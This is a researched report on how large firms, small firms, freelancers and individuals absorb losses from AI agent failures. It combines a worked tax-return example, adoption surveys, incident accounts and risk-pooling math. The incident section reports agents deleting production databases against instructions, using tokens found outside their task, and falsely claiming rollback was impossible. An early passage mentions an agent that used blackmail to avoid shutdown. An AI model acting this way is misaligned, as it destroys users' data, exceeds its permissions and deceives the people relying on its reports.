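# Who can absorb the failures of AI agents: large firms, small firms, freelancers and individuals

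## What does it mean to absorb an AI agent's failure?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending a payment, deleting a file or answering a customer, with little or no human approval of each step. An agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft for a person to send. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of how European law treats these systems, adds that agents pursue complex goals over time and use outside tools with only occasional human supervision. Companies use agents to write software and run parts of the business, and individuals use them for everyday chores.

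When an AI agent makes a mistake, someone bears the cost. A bank whose agent pays an invoice twice will probably find the duplicate at the next reconciliation and ask for the money back. A freelance designer whose agent makes the same mistake may not notice until a rent payment bounces.

An agent failure is an action or omission that the agent's user did not want and that causes a loss. It does not require an outside attacker. Often the agent is bad at part of the job. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that Anthropic, an AI company, set to run an office vending machine, which found suppliers competently but sold metal cubes below cost. In other cases the agent is good at the job but does it by means that nobody would have approved, as when an agent in a simulated company used blackmail to avoid being shut down. The difference matters little to the person left with the loss. Long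 tasks carry a further danger, because an early mistake can ruin all the later work that depends on it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the weak points of leading systems, though models have improved since then.

### The parties behind one wrong tax return

In an invented case, a bookkeeper who works alone has forty clients and pays a monthly fee for an agent that prepares and files their yearly tax returns. One client, a furniture restorer, bought machinery for $30,000, and the bookkeeper received the invoice twice, once by email and once as a scan. The agent deducts the cost twice, so the return understates the restorer's profit by $30,000 and, at a tax rate of 20%, the tax by $6,000. Nobody notices until the tax office writes fourteen months later.

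Several parties were involved in that return. The model developer trained the underlying AI model. The vendor built the bookkeeping agent around the model and sells the subscription (sometimes one company does both). Infrastructure providers supply the services the agent runs on and acts through. In this case they are a cloud host and an accounting platform, but in others they might include a bank or a payment network. The bookkeeper is the deployer, a business that uses an agent for its own tasks or to serve its customers. The restorer is the deployer's customer and may not know that an agent worked on the return.

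The EU's AI Act uses similar roles under other names: model provider, system provider and deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that knowledge and control are split among these parties. The developer has the engineers and understands the model, but cannot foresee every risk that appears once a vendor has connected it to particular tools. The deployer knows the business but very little about the model. They also note that in the United States, providers of ordinary software have at times pushed risk management onto end-users. They warn that this works badly when the people responsible lack practical control, which is largely the bookkeeper's position.

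### Detect, contain, recover, pay

A user's capacity to absorb a failure is the ability to detect it, contain it, recover from it and pay for any losses that can't be recovered.

To detect the error, someone has to check the return, know what a correct one looks like, and have an independent record to compare it with. The restorer's bank statement showed a single payment for machinery, so comparing it with the return would have exposed the double deduction. This comparison takes staff time and a log of what the agent filed. The agent's own report that the job went well is weak evidence, because the misreading that caused the error may also have affected the report.

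Containing a failure means stopping the agent from doing further damage. The bookkeeper has to switch the agent off or withdraw its logins, then find out where else the fault has spread. An agent that counted one scanned invoice twice may have made the same mistake for all forty clients. The search takes an hour if a log ties each deduction to a document, but otherwise the bookkeeper must go through every return again. Limits set in advance also help, such as a ceiling on payments or a rule that a person approves each filing.

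Some actions are easier to reverse than others. A backup restores a deleted database, an amended return corrects a filing, and a bank can sometimes recall a payment, but nobody can make a recipient forget a confidential email. The EU's AI Act mentions "backup or fail-safe plans" as a way for providers to make high-risk systems robust. However, most agents do not automatically count as high-risk, and an ordinary bookkeeping agent probably would not. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so for now a bookkeeper who uses an agent has good reason to keep copies.

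The user has to pay for the remaining damage with cash, credit or insurance, or claim the money from somebody further up the chain, which usually takes legal help. If the bookkeeper had caught the double deduction before filing, correcting it would have taken a few minutes. A user with plenty of money and no logs can survive a failure, but will pay for much damage that a poorer, better organised user would have avoided.

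### Whose loss it is, and how much of it nobody can prevent

Suppose the tax office demands the missing $6,000 from the restorer, plus a $1,200 penalty and $500 in interest, and an accountant charges the restorer $800 to correct the return. The $6,000 is not a loss because the restorer already owed it, though finding the money at short notice may be hard. The penalty, interest and accountant's fee add up to a $2,500 third-party loss, meaning a loss that falls on someone other than the agent's user. The bookkeeper also spends twenty unpaid hours, worth $60 each, checking the other thirty-nine returns. That time, worth $1,200 in total, is a first-party loss because it falls on the agent's user.

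A third-party loss can shift back to the person who used the agent. If the restorer claims the $2,500 and wins, the bookkeeper will have lost $3,700 in total, before any lawyer's fee. If the restorer never learns the cause, or chooses not to pursue a claim, the restorer bears the $2,500 loss. Someone who uses an agent only for household errands will mostly suffer first-party losses, while anyone who uses one to serve clients faces both kinds. Contracts, statutes and insurance policies often treat the two differently.

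Care reduces these losses without abolishing them. Say the agent makes an error of this sort in one return out of a hundred, and a ten-minute check of each return catches three errors out of four. The check costs the bookkeeper $400 a year in time and is worth it, since it prevents $1,110 of expected loss. What slips through comes to

40 returns × 0.01 × 0.25 × $3,700 = $370 a year.

Reviewing every return for another half hour would cost $1,200 a year and could save at most that $370, so a sensible bookkeeper would skip it. If the vendor and the developer have also taken reasonable precautions, the $370 is the residual risk, meaning the expected loss that remains after everyone involved has done so. This is an average over years in which the bookkeeper usually loses nothing but, about one year in ten, owes $3,700 all at once.

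### "Small" covers very different users

Statistical agencies and insurers classify businesses by headcount, but they use different bands. HSB, a specialty insurer owned by the reinsurance company Munich Re, counts a firm of 51 to 500 people as medium-sized, while the top band in the US Census Bureau's business survey starts at 250. Most firms are much smaller than either band. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of the workforce.

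The number of employees is a poor guide to how well a firm can absorb an agent's failure. A start-up with eight employees and fresh investment may have automatic backups, a year's cash, a law firm and engineers who read logs as part of their job, while a corner shop with eight employees has an owner who does the books after closing time. The table lists what such users typically have. These types are rough, and many real users fall between them.

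| User | To detect | To contain and recover | To pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm | Finance, IT and audit staff | Logs, tested backups, people on call | Reserves, insurance, in-house lawyers |
| Funded start-up | Engineers, but often few finance staff | Version control and backups | Investors' money while it lasts, an outside law firm |
| Corner shop | The owner, in the evening | Whatever the software offers by default | Takings, an overdraft, perhaps a general business policy |
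| Freelancer | The same person who delegated the task | Default settings and the client's patience | Personal savings |
| Individual | A glance at the bank statement | The bank's or the seller's help line | Household money |

### Having a good agent and surviving a bad one

Unequal exposure to agents' failures is a different problem from unequal access to good agents, which has its own literature. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, October 2025, revised August 2026) defines its subject as disparities in power and outcomes that may arise from differences in agents' availability (whether a person can get and use one at all), quality (how capable and dependable it is) and quantity (how many a user can run at once). The concern is roughly that a rich company with many excellent agents will negotiate and search better than a person with one mediocre agent or none. The paper also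 says that cheap, widely available agents could narrow old gaps by doing work that used to need costly experts.

Failure is a minor topic in this account. Sharp and colleagues list reliability as one of five components of agent quality, but they expect two others, core intelligence and tool use, to matter most for inequality. They note that people with fewer alternatives will probably rely more on their agents and so be more exposed to poor quality and service interruptions. They also ask how the law might give recourse to people harmed by disparities in agent quality, but they do not address the bookkeeper's problem of who pays when an agent makes a mistake while acting for its own user.

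Better access to agents would not solve this problem, because a large firm and a sole trader would still be unequally exposed even if their agents were equally good and failed equally often. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is entitled to an agent of adequate quality. Giving the furniture restorer such an agent, with access to the business account, would narrow the gap in access. But the restorer would then have to absorb the agent's failures, with the same savings as before and nobody on staff to read its logs.

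The two inequalities can also make each other worse. Sharp and colleagues expect vendors to sell more reliable performance in premium tiers, and many small users buy the cheap ones. Scribner (2026), in *How small businesses are really using AI around the country*, reported that 73% of small businesses in a Goldman Sachs survey spend $100 a month or less on AI. Britain's national statistics office, the ONS, found in June 2026 that retailers, hotels and restaurants most commonly get their AI as free software. Neither survey measured error rates, so whether these users suffer more mistakes is still a guess. The point about dependence has slightly better support. Among British businesses that use AI, 17% of those with fewer than ten staff told the ONS that they use it extensively, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more, although large firms were also much more likely to be unsure.

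### How many businesses are exposed

Published adoption figures differ widely. HSB, which has begun to offer small firms insurance for AI liability, announced in March 2026 that 74% of small and medium businesses use AI. Nine months later, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that 25.0% of all US establishments do, a figure that Goldman Sachs took from the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey. The later figure should have been higher, given the time between them.

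Firm size can't explain the gap either. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the Bureau's results up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four and 21.1% of those with five to nine. Any mix of these groups would average at most 40.7%, well below 74%.

Survey wording accounts for some of the difference in measured AI use. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. It then changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17% with no matching surge in actual use, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The question still covers only the past two weeks, so a firm that last used AI a month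 ago should answer no. European statisticians show firms a list of eight technologies, and the St. Louis Fed economists think such lists capture uses that the American question misses.

Estimates of AI adoption depend on whether firms are counted equally or weighted by their number of employees. Using one set of Census data, Bonney and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI, but 32% when weighted by employment. Allen cites a survey of executives, also weighted by employment, that reaches 78%. The weighted figures estimate the share of people who work at a firm with some AI in it, not the share of firms that use it.

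The highest figures for AI use among small businesses come from samples that are hard to generalise from. Scribner's 86% comes from 2,474 participants in a Goldman Sachs training programme, who are not typical small-business owners. The 66% in *Empowering Small Business* (2026) comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose key findings include the harm that limits on AI would do to its users. HSB, which describes its sample as 1,000 "Main Street" businesses, sells insurance. All three may have reported their results accurately, but the choice of whom to ask and what to count as use can change a result considerably. Allen adds that senior managers may now feel some pressure to say they use AI. Those who say yes may also use it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of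 firms used AI, while the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

The Census figure of about a quarter is the most reliable estimate of the share of American businesses that use AI, and Allen also recommends that survey for this purpose, but it counts AI in general rather than agents. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, with fieldwork from early 2025, did count agents separately. It found that 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agents, or about one in ninety of all businesses, but these figures are far too old to describe current use. The AI categories that the ONS reported in June 2026 do not list agents separately. Any business survey will also miss people like the furniture restorer, who received the tax office's letter without having adopted any AI.

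## What has happened when agents failed small businesses, freelancers and individuals?

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their daily business, including bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday, 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's then-flagship model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran into login details that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a virtual disk at the company's hosting provider. That disk held the live database that the rental firms were using. The deletion took about nine seconds and also erased the backups that the company could see.

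The founder, Jer Crane, published his account on X the next day under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Noticing the deletion had been easier than dealing with it. Within ten minutes, he had written publicly to the chief executive of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data.

Only safeguards already in place could have limited the damage, and several apparent safeguards did not work. The agent searched for a token, a kind of password that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and had not known that it could also delete volumes. Railway's system did not require confirmation. The agent's standing instructions warned against running destructive commands unasked, but nothing forced the model to follow them.

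When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. The press quoted the list at length, but a language model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything after the event.

At first, the newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers, the rental firms, rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment histories. Many of his newer customers were missing from the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them. These firms were small businesses too, and they had not chosen to give an agent access to their data.

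### Railway's account

Four days after the deletion, Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent's request carried a valid token, so the system honoured it as it would any other program's. He conceded that the agent's command took effect immediately and had no undo option, whereas a deletion through Railway's website could be reversed for 48 hours. The agent had reached an old part of the system that lacked this protection.

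Crane wrote that every Railway token gives its holder full control. Abdelwahab replied that some tokens were limited to a single workspace or project, but that the sign-up steps did not make the choice obvious and the easiest path gave more access than the work required. A narrower token would have protected Crane's other projects. But none of the ordinary tokens that Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of action, so an agent with a token for managing web addresses on the live system could apparently still have deleted that system's data.

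They also disagree about the backups. Crane had found a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and he concluded that these were not real backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, even those who haven't set up their own, and that the agent's command had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

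Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data within about 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connected with Crane on the Sunday. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, and said Railway had since patched the old command. Tom's Hardware's report on the recovery had no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

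Many people on X blamed Crane himself, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. He had left a powerful token where an agent could find it, and he had no recent copy of his customers' data outside Railway. A large firm's security staff would probably have objected to both. But Crane is a software founder who paid for a leading model and wrote safety rules for it, which is more than most small users will do.

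None of these accounts gives a figure for the loss. Crane lost at least a weekend, his customers did emergency work by hand, and he contacted lawyers, though how much he could claim would depend partly on the vendors' terms. If the data had not been recovered, the loss would have been far larger, and PocketOS and the rental firms would have borne most of it.

### What a customer without an audience gets

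The widely cited 30-minute recovery time is counted from when Cooper and Crane connected. Recovery took two days from the deletion, even though Crane had tagged Cooper within the first ten minutes and received a public reply saying that this should not be possible. After more than 30 hours, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. He then published his post, which drew 6.8 million views within days, and the recovery followed. Railway's engineers may have been close to an answer anyway, but the publicity probably made a difference.

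Railway's *Support* page describes the help other customers can expect. Those on the free and "Hobby" plans may get help from Railway staff on a community forum, but a reply is not guaranteed. Those on the "Pro" plan usually hear back within 72 hours. Customers who spend $5,000 a month are eligible for "Business Class" support, under which Railway promises to acknowledge an outage within one hour, at any time of day. An owner on the Pro plan who loses a database on a Friday evening could therefore wait until Monday evening for a reply that is still within Railway's usual time.

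Several customers on that forum had lost data much as Crane did. Most had made the mistake themselves and did not mention an AI agent, but the host's ability to undo a deletion does not depend on who ordered it. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a Pro customer described deleting the wrong volume on 13 April with the same command that Cursor's agent used eleven days later in the PocketOS incident. Nobody replied in public. The customer eventually marked the thread as solved, which could mean that Railway helped privately or that the customer gave up.

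Other customers did get answers, but these are hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's account. In about March 2026, a Railway employee wrote in *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* (2026) that the company did not maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes beyond the 48-hour window. In *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*, staff told the customer that they could not recover volume data after user-initiated deletions. In May, after the PocketOS rescue, a customer asked in *Production Data Loss* (2026) whether Railway held any infrastructure-level copies of its own, and was told that backups were opt-in.

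In June, a small developer on Railway's Hobby plan was using typed commands to clear out empty projects and accidentally deleted a live one, including a database that served merchants on the shopping platform Shopify. Abdelwahab had written in April that all deletions now had a 48-hour undo window. But according to the reply in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (2026), the window covered only deletions made through the website, and deletions made by typed command or by another program were immediate and permanent. Railway's storage team agreed to check whether the underlying data still existed, but the public thread ends without a result.

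The disaster backups may cover only some failures, or the support staff may not have known about them. Either way, Crane got an answer that these customers did not get, at least in public. We can't tell from a handful of threads how Railway usually treats small customers, since people whose data came back quickly have little reason to post.

One thread does involve an agent, though the cause is in dispute. After a major outage at Railway in May 2026, the owner of a small website reported in *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* (2026) that Railway's own AI agent had replaced the volume that held the site's data with an empty one. Staff eventually answered that the data was still there and that the outage had corrupted it. By then the site had been down for a week, and the owner had complained of losing customers. The owner had noticed the failure at once but could not recover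 from it. The advice was to make a backup before attempting a repair, but the Hobby plan did not allow the owner to make one.

### A false report, and a paid-for reply

A similar deletion made news in July 2025, nine months before PocketOS. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose product lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze in which it was supposed to change nothing. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. He tried anyway and recovered the data.

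In this case, it was hard to find out what had really happened. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent had reportedly also produced fake data and invented test results. Someone less experienced or less stubborn might have believed the message about the rollback and started again from nothing, making a recoverable failure permanent. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knew now, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

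Replit's chief executive publicly called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). A refund returns the price of the tool, which may be unrelated to the value of what it destroyed. Replit also announced changes more useful to other customers, including automatically separating test databases from live ones and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

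In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, a developer who runs online courses, lost his production database while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a new website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He recovered the data by paying for help. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he traces the failure step by step and is frank about his own mistakes.

The work relied on Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems and keeps a "state file" listing what it has built. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of his existing systems and began to build duplicates. He noticed the long list of new items, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it, restoring the old state file, which described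 the real course platform. The agent then proposed running the command that removes everything listed in the file. Grigorev saw the proposal and let the agent run the command because its reasoning looked sound.

The course site went down at about eleven at night, and two and a half years of students' homework and projects disappeared along with the automatic backups. Grigorev opened a support ticket, then upgraded to a higher tier of AWS support that promised a reply within an hour when a live system was down. The upgrade added about 10% to his cloud bill, and he had an answer in about 40 minutes. Amazon's staff found a backup that he could not see and restored the data, including a table of 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

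Grigorev blames himself for most of this, and later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" (Fortune, 2026). The agent had advised him to keep the new website's systems separate from the old ones, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He now reviews every plan, runs the commands himself, and tests each night that a backup can be restored. A company with an operations team would already have had people to do those jobs. Grigorev needed technical knowledge to describe the fault to Amazon, and he had to pay for a quick response, though it was an amount one person could afford.

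When individuals lose files, the only record is often their own complaint. In *CRITICAL*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user wrote that they had asked Google's Gemini model for a small change to a project and it had removed about 244 files, leaving what looked like an empty starter application. The user asked for the files to be restored, but the outcome is unknown. Vanlightly (2025) mentions a Gemini agent that deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, who was just trying it out. Crane's post lists a few more cases, including a user who lost a dissertation and an operating system after asking Cursor to find duplicate articles. Crane gives hardly any detail, and he was in an open dispute with Cursor when he compiled the list.

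### The court filings

Lawyers have left a far longer record of AI errors, because judges write them down. Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, keeps a database of court decisions about filings with material that an AI system had invented, typically citations of cases that never existed. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the count at 2,334 in late November 2026. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, and leaves out mere accusations.

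The people who filed such material were most often using chatbots, as Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported, so these are mostly not agent failures. Somebody received a draft and had the chance to check it before filing it. The cases still help show who bears the consequences when AI makes a mistake and the check fails, and there are enough of them to count.

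Hicks (2026) noted in November, in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, that most of the people involved had no lawyer. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed the American part of the database up to October 2025 and found 160 cases of people representing themselves and 114 that involved lawyers. She then looked up the sizes of the 129 firms in those 114 cases. Half (50.4%) were lawyers practising alone, and another 39.5% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Only eleven firms had more than 25 lawyers, and two of those had more than a thousand.

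The 90% figure for small firms is lower than their share of all law firms. Above the Law (2015), citing American Bar Association data, put the share of firms with 20 lawyers or fewer at 95%. Larger firms therefore appear more often than their number would predict. But comparing by number of firms favours small firms, because a firm with a thousand lawyers has a thousand people who might file a bad citation.

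A fairer comparison is with the number of lawyers, though the available figures are old. *Percentage of Solo Lawyers in Private Practice*, a slide based on American Bar Foundation data, shows that 46.9% of American lawyers in private practice worked alone in 1995. (They were about a third of all lawyers, but that total includes judges, government lawyers and company counsel.) If that share hasn't changed much, solo lawyers appear in Pfefferkorn's sample roughly in proportion to their numbers. There is no equally good comparison for firms of two to 25 lawyers. Above the Law also says that 95% of private-practice lawyers work in firms of up to 20, but the two 95% figures can't both be right, since the biggest 5% of firms must employ more than 5% of the lawyers.

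Pfefferkorn's figures show that the person who has to answer to a judge for an invented citation usually lacks the backing of a large organisation, and often has no lawyer. Her analysis does not show that lawyers in small practices are more likely to file invented citations than those in large firms. Testing that would require the number of filings each group prepares with AI, which nobody has.

The best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), shows how a shortage of resources can lead to an error. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT because their firm's limited research subscription made it hard to find federal cases. According to Charlotin's entry, when the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the missing decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in all, largely because they had stood by the false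 material instead of correcting it.

People without a lawyer may lose their case as a penalty for citing invented decisions. In a 2023 Maine lawsuit, the court dismissed a self-represented party's complaint for this reason and ordered that party to pay the other side's legal fees and costs. Some of these people would have lost anyway. An Australian court dismissed an appeal with fictitious citations the same year, and it found no merit in the rest of the argument either. Pfefferkorn points out that clients and opponents are also harmed. A lawyer's bad brief may weaken the client's case, while the other side's lawyers spend hours looking for decisions that do not exist.

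The problem may now be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November, with more than five weeks left in the fourth quarter, he had logged 117, and late discoveries will probably raise that number. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and told Robert that, all things considered, there were not that many cases. Charlotin has also built a tool that checks citations, so he would gain more from warning that the problem is serious.

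### A large firm's refund and small buyers' losses

In 2025 Deloitte Australia, part of one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting groups, made the same kind of error in a report on the welfare system. It had written the report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations for about A$440,000, using a generative AI model for part of the work. The report cited academic works that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

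Deloitte's size helped it recover from the error but not detect it. The firm had many trained reviewers, yet both it and the department missed the false references, which an academic at the University of Sydney found after publication. Deloitte was embarrassed, but it had staff to correct the report and could treat the refund as a minor expense. A freelance researcher who made the same mistake would have to pay the refund out of household money and might also lose a main client.

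Small buyers can also lose money on automation that never does the job. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sued Air AI, which sold software it said could hold phone conversations and replace human sales and service staff. The agency alleged that Air AI misled buyers, many of them small businesses, about what the software could do and how much they would earn with it, then failed to honour its refund guarantees. According to the complaint, some buyers lost as much as $250,000.

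When a product does not work as advertised, the buyer loses the purchase price and whatever they spent hoping to profit from it, which is a different kind of loss from Crane's. The complaint presents only one side's case, and the largest loss in it does not show what buyers typically lost. But it gives an amount, which accounts of the deletions rarely do, and that amount is large for a small business. The buyers also had no viral post to help them and needed a public agency to pursue the seller. How far that agency can protect businesses as well as consumers is a separate legal question.

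### What the records leave out

No one can calculate a failure rate from these cases. Railway alone has more than 1.8 million users and developers in its community, so half a dozen forum threads could reflect a very rare problem or a common one that few people write about. Comparing small users with large ones would require the number of failures and the number of tasks that agents carry out for each group, and public incident records contain neither.

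The best-documented victims are unusual people. Crane could reach millions of readers, Lemkin runs a community for software founders, and Grigorev writes a newsletter. All three understood their systems well enough to explain what had gone wrong, and all three got their data back. Their cases don't show that small users usually recover, because the stories with known endings come mostly from people who had the means to bring about a good ending. The record of the website owner on the Hobby plan stops with the site still down.

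Some kinds of failure are also easier to notice and publicise than others. A missing database stops a business within minutes and is easy to show in a screenshot. An agent that deducts an invoice twice, orders from the more expensive supplier or leaves a customer's message unanswered may cost a small firm money for months before anyone connects the loss to the agent. Some losses at large firms stay hidden because the firms can repair failures internally and have every incentive not to publicise them, so a lack of public cases is poor evidence that their agents fail less often.

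Records of even well-known incidents can be wrong. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, still reported significant data loss and did not mention the recovery seven months earlier. It also listed the case under real estate, although PocketOS mainly serves car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page, which is based on three reports, notes the recovery and counts the rental businesses among those harmed. A researcher using the OECD entry to add up losses would include one that Railway had largely reversed and assign it to the wrong industry.

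Insurers also want better data. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) call the risk from advanced AI agents "largely unpriced and invisible" and propose a shared database combining public incidents with insurers' private records. They also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and to set up a voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme like the one NASA runs for aviation. Trout's employer underwrites AI risk and would benefit from such data, but the gap he describes is evident in the cases above. Mandatory disclosure of severe incidents would still miss most freelancers' losses, since a freelancer's worst loss of the year may be a few thousand dollars. The anonymous scheme would suit small users better, provided they knew an agent had caused the loss and had time to report it.

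## Why does the same error rate hurt a small user more than a large one?

Small users would be worse off than large ones even if agents failed equally often for both, because a freelancer's losses don't average out over a year the way a large firm's do. We can't tell from incident records whether agents do fail more often for small users.

Suppose an agent fails on 0.5% of tasks, failures are independent, and each failure costs $8,000. The expected loss is 0.005 × $8,000 = $40 per task for any user. A large firm gives the agent 20,000 tasks a year, while a freelancer gives it 100 and keeps $10,000 in reserve.

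The standard deviation measures how far the number of failures in a typical year is from the average. For n independent tasks a year that each fail with probability p, it is √(np(1 − p)) failures.

| | Large firm | Freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year (n) | 20,000 | 100 |
| Expected failures (np) | 100 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost | $800,000 | $4,000 |
| Standard deviation, √(np(1 − p)) | 9.97 failures | 0.71 failures |
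| Standard deviation as a share of expected cost | 10% | 141% |

The firm has 200 times as many tasks and 200 times the expected cost, but the standard deviation of that cost is only about 14 times as large (the square root of 200). Combining many independent risks, which economists call pooling, makes the total more predictable relative to its size, so the firm can budget for agent failures much as it budgets for electricity.

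The freelancer can't, because nobody has half a failure. The possible years look like this:

- no failures: 0.995^100 = 60.6%
- exactly one: 100 × 0.005 × 0.995^99 = 30.4%
- two or more: 100% − 60.6% − 30.4% = 9.0%

The freelancer has a 39% chance of at least one failure in a year. One failure leaves $2,000 in the reserve, but two cost $16,000 and exhaust it. The chance of two or more failures is 9% a year, so a freelancer who refilled the reserve every January would have a 61% chance of exhausting it at least once in ten years.

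With the same agent and the same error rate, the freelancer also needs a much larger reserve per task than the firm. To have enough money in 99 years out of 100, the firm must be able to cover about 124 failures, or $992,000, which is 24% more than its expected loss. The freelancer must be able to cover three, or $24,000, which is six times the expected loss. The firm therefore sets aside about $50 a task and the freelancer $240.

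Two hundred such freelancers could get the same advantage as the firm by sharing their losses. Each would then owe about $4,000 a year, give or take $400. Insurance works this way, though an insurer would add its own costs and a margin.

### Putting a price on the uncertainty

Most people would pay something to exchange an uncertain loss for a certain one with the same average. The most they would pay on top of the expected loss is the risk premium. A standard approximation, named after the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, is

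risk premium ≈ ½ × relative risk aversion × variance of the loss ÷ wealth.

The freelancer's standard deviation is about $5,643, so the variance, which is its square, is about 31.8 million. Relative risk aversion measures how strongly someone dislikes gambling with a given share of their wealth, and textbook examples often set it at 2. If the freelancer's total wealth is $100,000, the premium is ½ × 2 × 31,840,000 ÷ 100,000 = $318 a year, or $3.18 a task. The same calculation for a firm worth $50 million gives $127 for all 20,000 tasks, or less than a cent each.

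For this fairly comfortable freelancer, $318 is a modest addition to an expected loss of $4,000. The formula's result of $3,184 for someone who owns only $10,000 means little, because the approximation holds only when losses are small relative to wealth, and two failures would cost more than this person has. They might pay far more than $3,184 to remove the risk if they would otherwise lose their home, or less if they could declare bankruptcy and start again, since they would never have to pay the full $16,000.

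Because the premium depends on the variance, the size of each failure matters more than the number of failures. An agent that failed a tenth as often would cut both the expected loss and the premium to about a tenth. A spending limit that reduced each failure from $8,000 to $800 would also cut the expected loss to a tenth, but it would cut the premium to a hundredth. A cautious freelancer therefore has strong reason to care about spending limits, even with a very reliable agent.

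### When one update reaches every task

The firm's advantage described so far depends on failures being independent, but its 20,000 tasks are not really independent if they all run on the same model. When a vendor changes the model or the software around it, every task can change at once.

This has happened on a small scale. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced a month of complaints about worse answers to three changes the company had made. Anthropic had changed how much its coding agent reasoned by default, introduced a caching fault that dropped earlier reasoning, and altered the agent's standing instructions to make it less wordy. The changes affected three Anthropic products but not the API, the direct connection developers use to build their own agents. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April.

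Suppose that in the invented example the agent fails on 0.4% of tasks in 19 years out of 20, and that a faulty update raises the rate to 2.4% in the other year. The long-run average is still 0.5%, or $40 a task. But the firm now loses about $640,000 in an ordinary year and $3.84 million in a bad one, and the standard deviation of its annual loss rises from 10% of the expected cost to 88%. Growth no longer helps much, since the figure would still be 87% for a firm with a million tasks. The freelancer's figure rises too, from 141% to 166%.

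Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a general version of this result. The two Federal Reserve researchers divide the harm from each agent into an independent part and a part that comes from a shock common to all agents on the same model. As the number of agents grows, the independent part averages out and the common part does not. The average harm per agent in the worst cases approaches

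M × p ÷ (1 − τ) + μ,

where M is the harm the shock does to each agent, p is the chance of the shock, 1 − τ is the share of worst cases under consideration (which must be at least p), and μ is the average independent harm. In the example, treating each task as an agent, the faulty update adds 2% × $8,000 = $160 a task and the ordinary failures cost $32. The loss in the worst 5% of years is therefore $160 × 0.05 ÷ 0.05 + $32 = $192 a task, almost five times the expected loss, no matter how many tasks the firm runs. The theorem can't tell us how often real updates go wrong, and Nagaraj and Lee describe their own numbers as illustrative.

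A large firm also faces a danger that someone with a single agent avoids, because its agents may read and react to one another's work. If each agent passes on half of the average harm from the others, the effect of a shock that hits them all doubles.

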